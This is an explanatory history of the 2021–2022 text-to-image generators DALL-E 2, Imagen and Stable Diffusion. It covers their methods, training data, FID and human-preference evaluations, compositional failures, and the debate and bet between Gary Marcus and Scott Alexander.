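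Saharia and colleagues also worked out why strong guidance spoils colours. Pixel values have to lie between −1 and 1, but a high guidance weight w pushes the predicted picture outside that range. The next step starts from values unlike any in training, and the error builds up. Cutting off values at −1 and 1 prevents the worst failures but leaves many pixels stuck at the limits, so the image looks oversaturated.

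The researchers' alternative, dynamic thresholding, chooses a limit s at each step so that a fixed percentage of pixel values lie between −s and s. If s is greater than 1, the program cuts values off at −s and s and divides everything by s. With s = 2, for example, 1.8 becomes 0.9, where simple cutting would have made it 1. This let Imagen use strong guidance and still produce natural-looking pictures.

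### Stable Diffusion

OpenAI and Google saved computing by drawing small pictures first. Stable Diffusion saves it by compressing the picture. Before training the diffusion model, Rombach and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one shrinks a picture into a compact form and the other restores it. The diffusion model then works entirely in the compact form, the latent space. Its loss is the one above, with the compressed picture z_t in place of x_t and the caption as an extra input:

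L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each contains 786,432 numbers. According to PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v-1-4-original*, a summary of the released model, Stable Diffusion shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four values at each position. That leaves 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The network that removes the noise works only on these numbers at every step, and the network that restores the full-size picture runs once at the end.

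The first DALL-E also compressed pictures, but more heavily. Rombach and colleagues argued that generators of that kind need heavy compression because the computation they require grows steeply with sequence length. Diffusion models can work with milder compression, which loses less detail.

To find how much to shrink the images, they trained otherwise identical models with each side reduced by a factor of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, using the same amount of computation for each. Training was slow at factors of 1 and 2, and at 32 quality soon stopped improving because too much detail had been lost. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. After two million training steps, the factor-8 model had an FID 38 points better than the factor-1 model, which worked directly on pixels. These models generated images from object category labels rather than captions, but the reduction in computation does not depend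 on what guides the image.

The caption enters through cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q holds a list of numbers for each position in the picture, and K and V each hold a list for every word. Multiplying Q by K scores how relevant each word is to each position. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. If a position's scaled scores are 2 for "capybara" and 0 for "sunrise", the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the position receives mostly V's information about the capybara. AttnGAN had used a similar mechanism in 2017. Imagen's developers found that this mechanism worked much better than averaging the whole caption into one list.

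Stable Diffusion differs from the text-to-image model in the 2021 paper, which had 1.45 billion weights and learned its own way of processing captions. According to a copy of the project's documentation on GitLink, Stable Diffusion uses the text half of a CLIP network to process the prompt, and its noise-removing network has 860 million weights. That is about a quarter the size of DALL-E 2's decoder. The French trade publication ActuIA reported that the developers had also drawn on Katherine Crowson's diffusion models, DALL-E 2 and Imagen.

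Compression made it possible for people to run Stability AI's generator at home. In its August announcement, the company promised 512-pixel pictures in a few seconds on consumer graphics cards with under 10 gigabytes of memory. Other generators usually ran on servers because they needed several Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, according to PC Gamer's *Upcoming AI image generator will run on an RTX 3080*.

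### Training data and computing power

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2's prior, decoder and enlargers on about 250 million pictures, the same collection it had used for the first DALL-E. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, gives a figure of 650 million, but that is the number used to train the CLIP network inside the system. OpenAI also tried training the other parts on that larger, noisier collection, but the generated pictures were worse.

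Google trained Imagen on about 460 million image-text pairs of its own and 400 million from LAION-400M, a public collection released in 2021. Each of Imagen's networks trained for 2.5 million steps on 2,048 pairs at a time, or about six passes through the data. Outside researchers had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M, and Google gave this as one of its reasons for keeping Imagen private.

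Stable Diffusion learned from a much larger successor to that collection. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion had English text, 2.26 billion had text in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion had text whose language software could not identify, often names of products or places. Google had trained one of its own networks on 6.6 billion pairs but had not shared the pairs.

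LAION built the collection the way it had built LAION-400M, but on a larger scale. About 300 small rented computers, each with one gigabyte of memory, downloaded the images. Each processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so together they would need about four to six months to download 50 billion images. LAION then discarded English pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the 50 billion.

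Schuhmann and colleagues also made smaller collections: 170 million high-resolution pictures, and 120 million attractive ones, which they picked with a simple formula applied to CLIP's output. Stable Diffusion was trained first on the large collection and then on the more selective ones. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 237,000 steps at 256 pixels on the English pairs, then 194,000 steps at 512 pixels on the high-resolution pictures. The last stage before the public release was 225,000 steps on a set chosen for beauty, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. CLIP was therefore used to filter the training pairs, help select the attractive pictures and encode the user's prompt.

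LAION had tagged unsafe pictures, about 3% of the total, and left them in so that researchers could study them. It recommended using the collection in its current form only for academic research and advised against building it into products without careful checks. Stability AI had supported the creation of LAION-5B, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*, yet the company released a model trained on the dataset under a licence that allowed commercial use.

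The companies disclosed less about computing power. OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2 gives neither the hardware nor the training time. Google used 256 of its TPU v4 chips for Imagen's base model and 128 for the models that enlarged its images. Stability AI said that it had trained Stable Diffusion on its cluster of 4,000 A100 chips over about a month, but the technical documents suggest a far smaller effort. PromptLayer's summary gives 256 A100s, and a model card by Rombach and Esser gives 150,000 hours of A100 time. If both describe the same run, it would have taken about 24 days, which is consistent with the month but not with the use of all 4,000 chips.

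### Which parts were new?

| Ingredient | First appeared | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 2021** | | |
| Drawing a small picture and enlarging it | 2015 | DALL-E 2, Imagen |
| Diffusion | 2015; high-quality pictures in 2020 | All three |
| Attention-based networks (transformers) | 2017 | All three |
| Learned compression of pictures | 2017; the VQGAN version in 2020 | Stable Diffusion |
| T5 language model | 2019 | Imagen |
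| **New in 2021** | | |
| CLIP | January | DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion |
| Training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to draw from text | January | All three |
| Classifier-free guidance | December | All three |
| Diffusion in latent space, steered by captions | December | Stable Diffusion |
| **New in 2022** | | |
| A prior that turns captions into CLIP picture embeddings | April | DALL-E 2 |
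| A very large text-only language model as the prompt reader | May | Imagen |
| Dynamic thresholding | May | Imagen |
| A public collection of billions of pairs | During the year | Stable Diffusion |

The 2022 generators had forerunners. Ramesh and colleagues cited work from 2021 in which one diffusion model generated a compact description and another turned it into a picture, much like their prior and decoder. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged that a GAN had already used a language model, BERT, to process captions. Their contribution was to use a much larger language model and show how much its size mattered.

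*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes DALL-E 2 as "a mixture of GLIDE and CLIP with a lot of engineering behind it". That is fair as a list of parts, but it omits the prior, which produced DALL-E 2's clearest advantage over GLIDE. DALL-E 2's images were no more realistic than the full GLIDE model's in OpenAI's own test.

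## How large was the jump when measured?

The tie between OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and GLIDE suggests that much of the improvement people noticed in 2022 had already happened by December 2021. Developers can test this with FID, a score that a program calculates from the pictures, or with human preference tests, in which people choose between pictures from two systems.

### How FID works

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance as a way to evaluate GANs and claimed that it was more consistent than the inception score. An image-recognition network called Inception converts each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its visual features. The program does this for a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones. For each set it calculates the average list, μ, and a table, Σ, that records how much each number varies and how the numbers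 vary together. The score is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

where r stands for real and g for generated. The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. In the second, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table, and the result grows as the two sets differ in how they vary. A score of zero means that the averages and the variation are identical.

If Inception gave only one number per picture, the formula would shrink to

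FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real pictures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that returned the same picture every time, with exactly the right average, would have a standard deviation of 0 and a score of 1, however good the picture was.

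To calculate FID for a text-to-image generator, developers usually pick 30,000 captions at random from the part of COCO kept for testing. They generate a 256-by-256-pixel picture for each caption and compare the results with COCO's real photographs. The calculation doesn't use the captions, so shuffling the pictures until hardly any matched its caption would not change the FID.

### The scores from 2017 to 2022

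The table gives FID on COCO captions, where lower is better. Most of the figures come from comparisons in the GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen papers. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) describes XMC-GAN, and DM-GAN, DF-GAN and LAFITE are also GANs. Google's Parti, from *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), predicts image tokens as the first DALL-E did, but with 20 billion weights. *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023), a paper by outside researchers, reports the Stable Diffusion score.

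| System | Date | Trained on COCO | Not trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | November 2017 | 35.49 | |
| DM-GAN | 2019 | 32.64 | |
| DF-GAN | 2020 | 21.42 | |
| XMC-GAN | January 2021 | 9.33 | |
| DALL-E | January 2021 | | about 28 (OpenAI) or 17.89 (Google) |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | | 7.27 |
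| Parti | June 2022 | 3.22 | 7.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | | 9.22 |

On these figures, two GANs from 2021, XMC-GAN and LAFITE, scored better than DALL-E 2, and LAFITE came within a point of Imagen. But both GANs had trained on COCO's own photographs and captions, which is a large advantage in a test of how closely pictures resemble COCO's. Without that training, LAFITE scored 26.94, about as bad as DALL-E. Parti improved from 7.23 to 3.22 when Google gave it extra training on COCO. The GANs' scores show how well they imitated one collection of everyday photographs, but little about how they would handle prompts unlike COCO's captions, such as a capybara at sunrise.

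The right-hand column has a milder version of the same problem. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) argues that the test favours models whose training pictures and captions resemble COCO's. Its own model scores only 18.74, worse than GLIDE in 2021. The paper attributes this partly to its training captions, three-quarters of which average 100 tokens against 17 in COCO, and partly to a training collection that consists mainly of artistic pictures. The model's developers had a reason to explain away a poor score, but both differences are real.

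DALL-E's training data, which OpenAI reused for GLIDE and DALL-E 2, included about 21% of COCO's test photographs, though without their COCO captions. When OpenAI removed those photographs from the comparison, FID worsened only slightly, from 12.24 to 12.89 for GLIDE and from 10.39 to 10.87 for DALL-E 2. Some of that increase may come from the smaller reference set, which tends to raise FID.

### When the largest step happened

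Among models not trained on COCO, the largest improvement was from DALL-E to GLIDE, in December 2021, when the score fell by almost 16 points, based on OpenAI's figure for DALL-E. DALL-E 2 then improved on GLIDE by less than 2 points, and Imagen improved on DALL-E 2 by about 3. Among models trained on COCO, the largest single drop was 12 points, with XMC-GAN in January 2021.

The size of the improvement from DALL-E to GLIDE depends on DALL-E's score, which is uncertain. Saharia and colleagues at Google list it as 17.89, ten points better than OpenAI's own figure. In the original DALL-E paper, Ramesh and colleagues wrote only that the model came within 2 points of the best earlier system. Methods also differed, as OpenAI cropped COCO's photographs to a square, while most earlier text-to-image researchers squeezed them. With Google's figure, GLIDE's improvement shrinks to under 6 points. That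 is still the largest improvement in points, but as a percentage it is only slightly larger than Imagen's improvement on DALL-E 2.

Part of DALL-E's bad score came from its heavy compression, which left the pictures slightly soft. When Ramesh and colleagues blurred the real and generated pictures equally, DALL-E beat every earlier system by about 6 points. GLIDE did not compress its pictures this way. OpenAI trained GLIDE on the same dataset as DALL-E with roughly as much computing power, so its gain over DALL-E came mainly from the change of method.

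Hardly anyone outside OpenAI saw the improvement from DALL-E to GLIDE at the time, because the GLIDE paper showed sample pictures but OpenAI kept the full model private. Most people who compared the DALL-E samples of January 2021 with the DALL-E 2 samples of April 2022 therefore saw two improvements at once, from DALL-E to GLIDE and from GLIDE to DALL-E 2. GLIDE accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall in FID from DALL-E to DALL-E 2 by OpenAI's figures, or three-quarters using Google's figure for DALL-E.

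### What people preferred

In a preference test between two generators, 50% means people chose each equally often. In a test against real photographs, it would mean people could not tell the generated pictures from the real ones. OpenAI let its judges answer that neither picture was clearly better. In the GLIDE tests, each such answer counted as half a win for each system, which pulls results towards 50%. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error near 50% is about 3 points either way.

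The percentages below are the share of choices that went to the first system named.

| Comparison | More realistic | Better match to caption | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E against DF-GAN | 90.0% | 93.3% | 1,000 captions, five judges each |
| GLIDE against DALL-E | 87% | 69% | 1,000 comparisons per question |
| DALL-E 2 against DALL-E | 88.8% | 71.7% | |
| DALL-E 2 against GLIDE | 48.9% | 45.3% | 1,000 comparisons per question |
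| Imagen against real photographs | 39.5% | | 200 captions, 73 ratings each |

The first row counts majority votes and the others count individual choices, so its apparently larger win can't be compared directly with theirs. Majority votes exaggerate a preference. If each of five judges independently chose DALL-E's picture 75% of the time, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time.

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared their model with DALL-E under three conditions. When each system's pictures were used without any selection, people found GLIDE's more realistic 84–91% of the time, depending on how much randomness DALL-E used, and a better match to the caption 80–83% of the time. When CLIP picked DALL-E's best attempt for each caption and GLIDE had only one try, people preferred GLIDE on realism nearly as often, but on captions only 69–71% of the time. When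 the researchers also passed GLIDE's pictures through DALL-E's compressor, which blurred them, its rates fell to 66–72% on realism and 61–63% on captions. So a good part of GLIDE's advantage in realism was sharpness, but people preferred its pictures even without it.

OpenAI published the comparison of DALL-E 2 with the first DALL-E on its product web page. The DALL-E 2 paper contains no such test, so these figures deserve less weight than the others, but they are very close to GLIDE's. If preferences are consistent, the odds from two tests can be multiplied. Raters preferred GLIDE to DALL-E for realism 87% of the time, or odds of 6.7 to 1, and DALL-E 2 to GLIDE 48.9% of the time, or odds of 0.96 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives DALL-E 2 a win over DALL-E about 86% of the time, and OpenAI reported 88.8%. The same calculation for captions gives 65%, against a reported 71.7%, perhaps because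 the product followed captions better than the research version. Either way, GLIDE already had most of DALL-E 2's measured advantage over DALL-E. DALL-E 2 also added variety and larger pictures.

Google was the only one of these companies to test its generator against real photographs. Saharia and colleagues took 200 captioned COCO photographs, generated a picture from each caption, and asked people which of the two looked more real. They excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong. People chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when the researchers left out captions that mentioned people. (The paper's text gives 39.2% and 43.6%.) One simple way to read 39.5% is that people recognised the photograph about one time in five and otherwise guessed. Without the captions that mentioned people, it would be about one time in eight.

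People also judged whether a caption accurately described a single picture, with 100 points for yes, 50 for somewhat and 0 for no. Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the real photographs 91.9. Both tests used pictures only 256 pixels wide, which hides many faults. COCO's captions are also short and describe everyday scenes, so even a perfect result would not show that Imagen could draw anything a user asked for.

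Google compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, GLIDE, an early latent diffusion model and VQGAN+CLIP. It used DrawBench, its own set of 200 harder prompts, whose categories include colours, counting, spatial positions and misspelled words. For each category, 25 raters looked at eight pictures from each of two systems and chose the better set or said they were indifferent. Google published the percentages only as a chart, but reported that raters clearly preferred Imagen to the other four systems on both quality and match to the prompt.

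Google did not pick out its best pictures for this test, and OpenAI's researchers supplied the GLIDE pictures. The choice of prompts is a weaker point, because some were based on DALL-E 2's known failures. One category came from an article by Gary Marcus and two colleagues on DALL-E 2's weaknesses, and another from difficult prompts that DALL-E 2 users had posted on Reddit. Some of the win against DALL-E 2 may therefore be due to the prompts, though this would not explain the wins against the other three systems.

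### Where the measurements go wrong

FID and people disagreed about the same generator. Nichol and colleagues got GLIDE's best FID with a guidance strength of 1.5, but people preferred its pictures at 3.0. The researchers turned people's choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of d points implies a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With guidance at 3.0, GLIDE's pictures rated 171 Elo points above its unguided ones for realism and 217 points above them for matching the caption. These gaps imply that raters would prefer the guided picture 73% and 78% of the time, respectively. FID gets worse over part of the range between no guidance and 3.0 because stronger guidance reduces variety. Ramesh and colleagues conceded in the DALL-E 2 paper that FID does not always agree with human judgement.

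Another automatic score, which developers often use to measure how well pictures match their captions, is based on CLIP, and it failed in a different way. GLIDE scored higher when steered with CLIP than with classifier-free guidance, but people preferred the classifier-free pictures about 62% of the time for matching the caption and 71% for realism. Nichol and colleagues suspected that steering with CLIP produced pictures that scored well because of the scoring network's mistakes.

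FID on COCO also leaves out much of what impressed the public. It compares images with photographs, so it doesn't measure how convincing an oil painting is. It is usually computed at 256×256 pixels, which misses the finer detail in the 1024×1024 images that DALL-E 2 and Imagen could produce. Small differences in FID between papers mean little. DF-GAN, for example, scores 21.42 in OpenAI's and Google's tables but 19.32 in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025). The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* avoids ranking systems across papers because scores depend on the training data, image size, number of sampling steps and test procedure.

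The preference tests measure what people notice, but OpenAI and Google ran all of them and chose the questions, the captions and the settings for their own systems. Before comparing DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, OpenAI tuned both using a program that predicted human choices from 15,000 earlier comparisons, which seems fair because both systems were its own. Nobody outside the companies could repeat the tests on the full GLIDE or on Imagen.

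The companies selected the pictures in their announcements, so the sample pages that spread online in April and May 2022 showed the generators at their best. The tests of GLIDE and Imagen mostly used random output, which makes them a better guide to what a user could expect from one attempt.

The best support for OpenAI's account of GLIDE comes from Meta, a competitor with no reason to flatter it. In March 2022, before DALL-E 2 appeared, *Make-A-Scene* (2022) presented Meta's own generator and reported that GLIDE "demonstrates vastly improved results over DALL-E", an improvement the public had not yet seen.

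## What did the 2022 generators still get wrong?

Most of the preference tests used COCO's captions, which describe ordinary scenes with objects in their usual places. People who asked for less common arrangements soon found prompts that the new generators could not follow. In OpenAI's own paper introducing DALL-E 2, Ramesh and colleagues showed that it struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and reported that its predecessor GLIDE did better.

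### Swapped colours and positions

Ramesh and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 2 mixed up objects' properties because the CLIP embedding, the list of numbers that the model produces from the caption before drawing anything, does not explicitly tie each property to its object. Suppose a toy version of the list had only four entries, for red, blue, cube and sphere, with a 1 for anything the caption mentions. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" would both become (1, 1, 1, 1). With entries for red cube, blue cube, red sphere and blue sphere instead, they would become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Real embeddings are much richer, but they can lose the same kind of information.

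Ramesh and colleagues had good evidence for their suspicion. When the decoder redrew existing pictures from their embeddings, it mixed up the colours of two objects and sometimes their relative sizes. No caption was involved, so the wording could not have caused the errors. Google's researchers also found that DALL-E 2 was considerably worse at giving objects the right colours than GLIDE, an OpenAI system four months older. They were testing both against their own Imagen, so they had no reason to favour either.

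CLIP's training is a likely reason. CLIP learned to pick the right caption for a picture out of 32,768, and it could usually do this just by recognising what the picture contained, because the other captions rarely mentioned the same objects with their colours swapped. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) tested CLIP on simple coloured shapes and found that it could recognise the colours and shapes but did no better than chance at matching one to the other. Imagen and Stable Diffusion could sometimes match them.

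Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, measured how often DALL-E 2 got a simple relation right. They combined 15 relations, such as "on", "under" and "helping", with 12 objects and characters to make 75 short prompts. They kept the first 18 pictures for each prompt and asked 169 people to pick out every picture that matched. On average, people accepted 22% of the pictures. They accepted 17% for physical relations such as "under" and 28% for relations between characters.

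DALL-E 2 was far better at drawing familiar scenes than odd ones. People accepted 87% of its pictures for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman took this as a sign that the model often succeeded because its training data included many similar pictures, without having learned what "touching" means in general. They could not check this because OpenAI had not released the training data.

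Ordinary users would have noticed the problem less than these figures suggest, because DALL-E 2 gave them four pictures per prompt and they could keep the best. If each picture has an independent chance p of matching, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

At p = 0.22 that is 63%. It is 37% for the monkey and the iguana, and almost 100% for the child and the bowl.

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote 14 prompts aimed at suspected weaknesses and generated ten pictures for each. DALL-E 2 drew at least one fully correct picture for five of the prompts, but it didn't get all ten right for any prompt. The researchers noted that an artist choosing among candidates cares about the best picture in ten, while anyone who needs a reliable system has to care about all ten. Because they chose hard prompts, these results are weak evidence of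 how well DALL-E 2 did in typical use. They also found that it almost always included every object when a prompt named only two or three, and that it correctly drew a maple tree in January without leaves.

Imagen did better on many such prompts. In Google's DrawBench comparison, people preferred it to DALL-E 2 for matching the prompt in 7 of the 11 categories and for picture quality in all 11. According to Saharia and colleagues, its lead was especially large for colours, positions and quoted text. Imagen also beat GLIDE in 8 categories for matching and 10 for quality. Google had replaced CLIP with a text encoder that was much larger and of a different kind, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered more.

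### Counting, hands, faces and written words

When Marcus and colleagues asked for a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring, one picture in ten had seven pieces, and those pieces could not all have come from the same pear. CLIP's weakness at counting probably contributed to these errors.

Early users complained about hands, which DALL-E 2 drew well mainly in familiar poses such as playing an instrument. They also found that faces came out distorted in group scenes, though a single face in the middle of a picture could look fine. Ramesh and colleagues reported a similar loss of detail in complex scenes such as Times Square, and attributed it to the system's first step, which produces an image only 64 pixels wide. A face that takes up a twentieth of that width is about three pixels across, so the enlarging models have to generate the rest of the detail.

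Text in the images usually came out as gibberish. When asked for a sign that says "deep learning", DALL-E 2 drew signs with jumbled letters. One early user found that it could reliably spell "STOP" only on a stop sign. Ramesh and colleagues suggested that CLIP's embedding may not record spelling precisely. They also pointed out that the system receives its prompt as tokens rather than individual letters, so it can write a token only if it has seen that token written out in a training image.

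In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), researchers typed some of the model's gibberish back in as prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, and a sentence combining it with another invented phrase sometimes produced birds eating insects. The researchers called their study very preliminary.

### Words with two meanings

Given the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", DALL-E 2 often drew both the animal and a wooden bat, where a person would picture only one. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) studied this fault and two related ones in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, generating 12 pictures for each prompt. Where they could, they ran a control prompt that changed the word thought to cause the feature, to check whether DALL-E 2 added the feature anyway.

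| Fault | Example | Prompts | Pictures with the fault | Same feature in control pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word becomes two things | "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" | 17 | 80% | no control |
| A description spreads to another object | "a fish and a gold ingot" (gives a goldfish) | 6 | 97% | 15% |
| One object changes another | "a zebra and a street" (gives a zebra crossing) | 10 | 92.5% | 6.6% |

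The controls make this good evidence that the words caused the faults. The percentages don't estimate how often users would see these faults, because Rassin and colleagues chose prompts that brought them out. Adding a word usually fixed the problem. For example, "a fruit bat" produced only the animal. The researchers could also trigger the fault without using the word "crane": "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both the bird and the machine.

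In informal tests, Stable Diffusion showed the fault less often. Rassin and colleagues suspected this was because it often ignored parts of the prompt.

### "Horse rides astronaut"

Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that neural networks represent relations badly. Two months later, in *Horse rides astronaut*, he used generated images to support that argument. He conceded that DALL-E 2 and Imagen were impressive and that "even a hardened skeptic like myself can't help but be amazed", but he objected to the companies' claims about language. Google had credited Imagen with a "deep level of language understanding", and an OpenAI researcher had called models like DALL-E 2 a crucial step towards general intelligence.

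Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but it failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut in all four examples Marcus found. Google's paper listed that prompt in a category called "conflicting", where both Imagen and DALL-E 2 did poorly. Defenders replied on Twitter that the training pictures might be at fault, or that Imagen had the common sense to know that horses don't ride people. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, got the picture by wording the request more carefully.

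Marcus thought this proved that the failure lay in how Imagen interpreted the sentence, since it could draw the scene. He inferred that the system was closer to matching keywords than to working out meaning from words and grammar, so he doubted even its success with the astronaut on the horse. He admitted that Google had not let him try the system, and compared his analysis to "found art".

His conclusion about reading is sound, but he dismissed one of the replies too quickly. A generator learns what pictures usually show as well as what words mean. Its tendency to put the astronaut on top may be too strong for a short prompt to overcome, while a more explicit prompt succeeds. This is still a failure of reading, since a human illustrator would have understood the short prompt, but it is a matter of degree, and a better text reader could reduce it.

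In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in June that larger models would fix such errors. He took nine prompts that Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failures and ran them through a newer version of the language model, GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked it. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and half-jokingly forecast that "in a year or two" a much bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E 3 would solve all of DALL-E 2's problems. He granted that, even then, Marcus could still be right that something deeper was missing. A commenter called Vitor thought that the errors occurred because the models had no internal model of the world, and that fixing them might require solving AI as a whole.

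### Scott Alexander's bet

Vitor and Alexander bet $100 on five prompts, including a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth, and a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The best generator available on 1 June 2025 would draw each prompt ten times, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture got every detail right. In September 2022, Alexander's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gave Imagen three, Google's Parti two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none, though Google's rules had made him replace the people with robots. Readers disputed his marking, so Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked ten of its workers to judge Imagen's pictures. They clearly accepted only a cat in a top hat, and split five to five over whether a llama had a bell on its tail. Alexander agreed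 to wait. Surge AI gave DALL-E 3 two out of five in January 2024. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reported that ChatGPT's GPT-4o got all five on 1 June 2025, and the agreed judge, the online writer Gwern, confirmed that Alexander had won.

Progress was slower than optimists expected. Alexander had written in 2022 that he expected such problems to disappear within "a few months". On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 85 forecasters answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), and their combined estimate was a 90% chance of a yes. No model won the bet that year. Even late in 2024, people disagreed about how to score the pictures. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, while Alexander gave a similar set of its pictures three.

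In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but disputed Alexander's claim that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row, and its first attempt gave the person two arms and the bear two heads. Alexander had also found a prompt that failed, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven. He compared the failure to a person trying to keep a long request in mind after hearing it once, while Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

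### Where the failures stood in 2025 and 2026

The best test of what had changed is *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which gave DALL-E 3 the prompts that Conwell and Ullman had used on DALL-E 2, after rewording 25 of the 75 to get past OpenAI's content rules. DALL-E 3 did better on every relation. For "on", "in" and "near", people accepted more than 80% of its pictures, compared with less than 40% for DALL-E 2.

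Fu and colleagues then reversed some of the prompts, asking for a rabbit chasing a tiger, for example, and DALL-E 3 did significantly worse, especially with "on", "in" and "chasing". They also wrote 60 prompts with two relations each, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder, and most combinations scored poorly. They suggested that unlikely scenes were harder because the training data contained fewer of them, but a prompt's likelihood was only weakly linked to its score (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match). They made sure DALL-E 3 received the exact prompts, but OpenAI's software sometimes rewrites prompts first, so ordinary users may have had better results.

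DALL-E 3 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o's success on the bet suggests that newer generators have improved further, but progress has been uneven. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) reports that a generator that processes prompts with CLIP still sometimes gave one object's properties to another, and offers much the same explanation as OpenAI did in 2022. GPT-4o still made counting mistakes in June 2025, when Marcus got a bear with two heads instead of three. None of these tests scored hands, faces in crowds or spelling, so they don't show how much those faults had diminished.

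The 2022 leap was smaller than it looked in one respect. DALL-E 2 correctly drew a simple relation between two objects about one time in five, though the showcase pictures suggested that it could draw any scene a user described. It also handled colours worse than the earlier GLIDE. The pictures did look better than before, and many users needed little more. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson called the visual quality "stunning" and thought an amateur could get something striking and close enough with very little effort.

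Later systems fixed most of the simple errors of relation and colour, but this took about three years. It is less clear whether scale fixed them, as Alexander had predicted. DALL-E 3 did not solve all of DALL-E 2's problems, and the later successes came from systems that may have differed from it in more than size. GPT-4o still failed on longer and stranger requests in June 2025, so Marcus's objection still applied in a narrower form.

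## How did researchers and commentators react in 2022?

*Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022), published in Fortune on the day DALL-E 2 came out, announced in its headline that OpenAI had "just revolutionized digital image making", and mentioned in its last paragraph that the model sometimes wrongly drew the red cube below the blue one. Many early reactions were roughly similar, in that people knew about the faults, or could easily have found them, but were amazed anyway. Some were amazed by the pictures themselves, some by the sudden public interest, and some by the thought that artists' jobs might change before truck drivers' did.

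### The quality of the pictures

Kahn wrote that the first DALL-E drew in a cartoonish way, often on a plain background, while DALL-E 2 could add complex backgrounds, realistic shadows and reflections. People with serious artistic skill could already make such pictures on a computer, but now a user only had to type a few words.

In June, the technology journalist Casey Newton called DALL-E 2 "a radical leap forward" in Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. He ranked it with the first time he summoned an Uber or saw a YouTube video embedded in a web page. Each prompt produced ten pictures in about 15 seconds, and nearly every time he swore out loud and laughed at how good they were. He also wrote that DALL-E 2 had improved at understanding how objects relate to each other, and gave a koala dunking a basketball as an example. DALL-E 2 succeeded with the koala but got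 most of the pictures in Conwell and Ullman's test of simple relations wrong.

In his New York Times column of 24 August, *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, Roose (2022) reported "jaw-dropping realism" and planned to frame one of the pictures for his wall. OpenAI had invited both Roose and Newton to try the system, Newton after he joked online about the hours he would waste on it. Both journalists worried about fake images, but OpenAI had decided who could write from experience. Both also compared the system with the first DALL-E, from January 2021. Neither mentioned GLIDE, OpenAI's generator of December 2021, which had already made most of the measured improvement.

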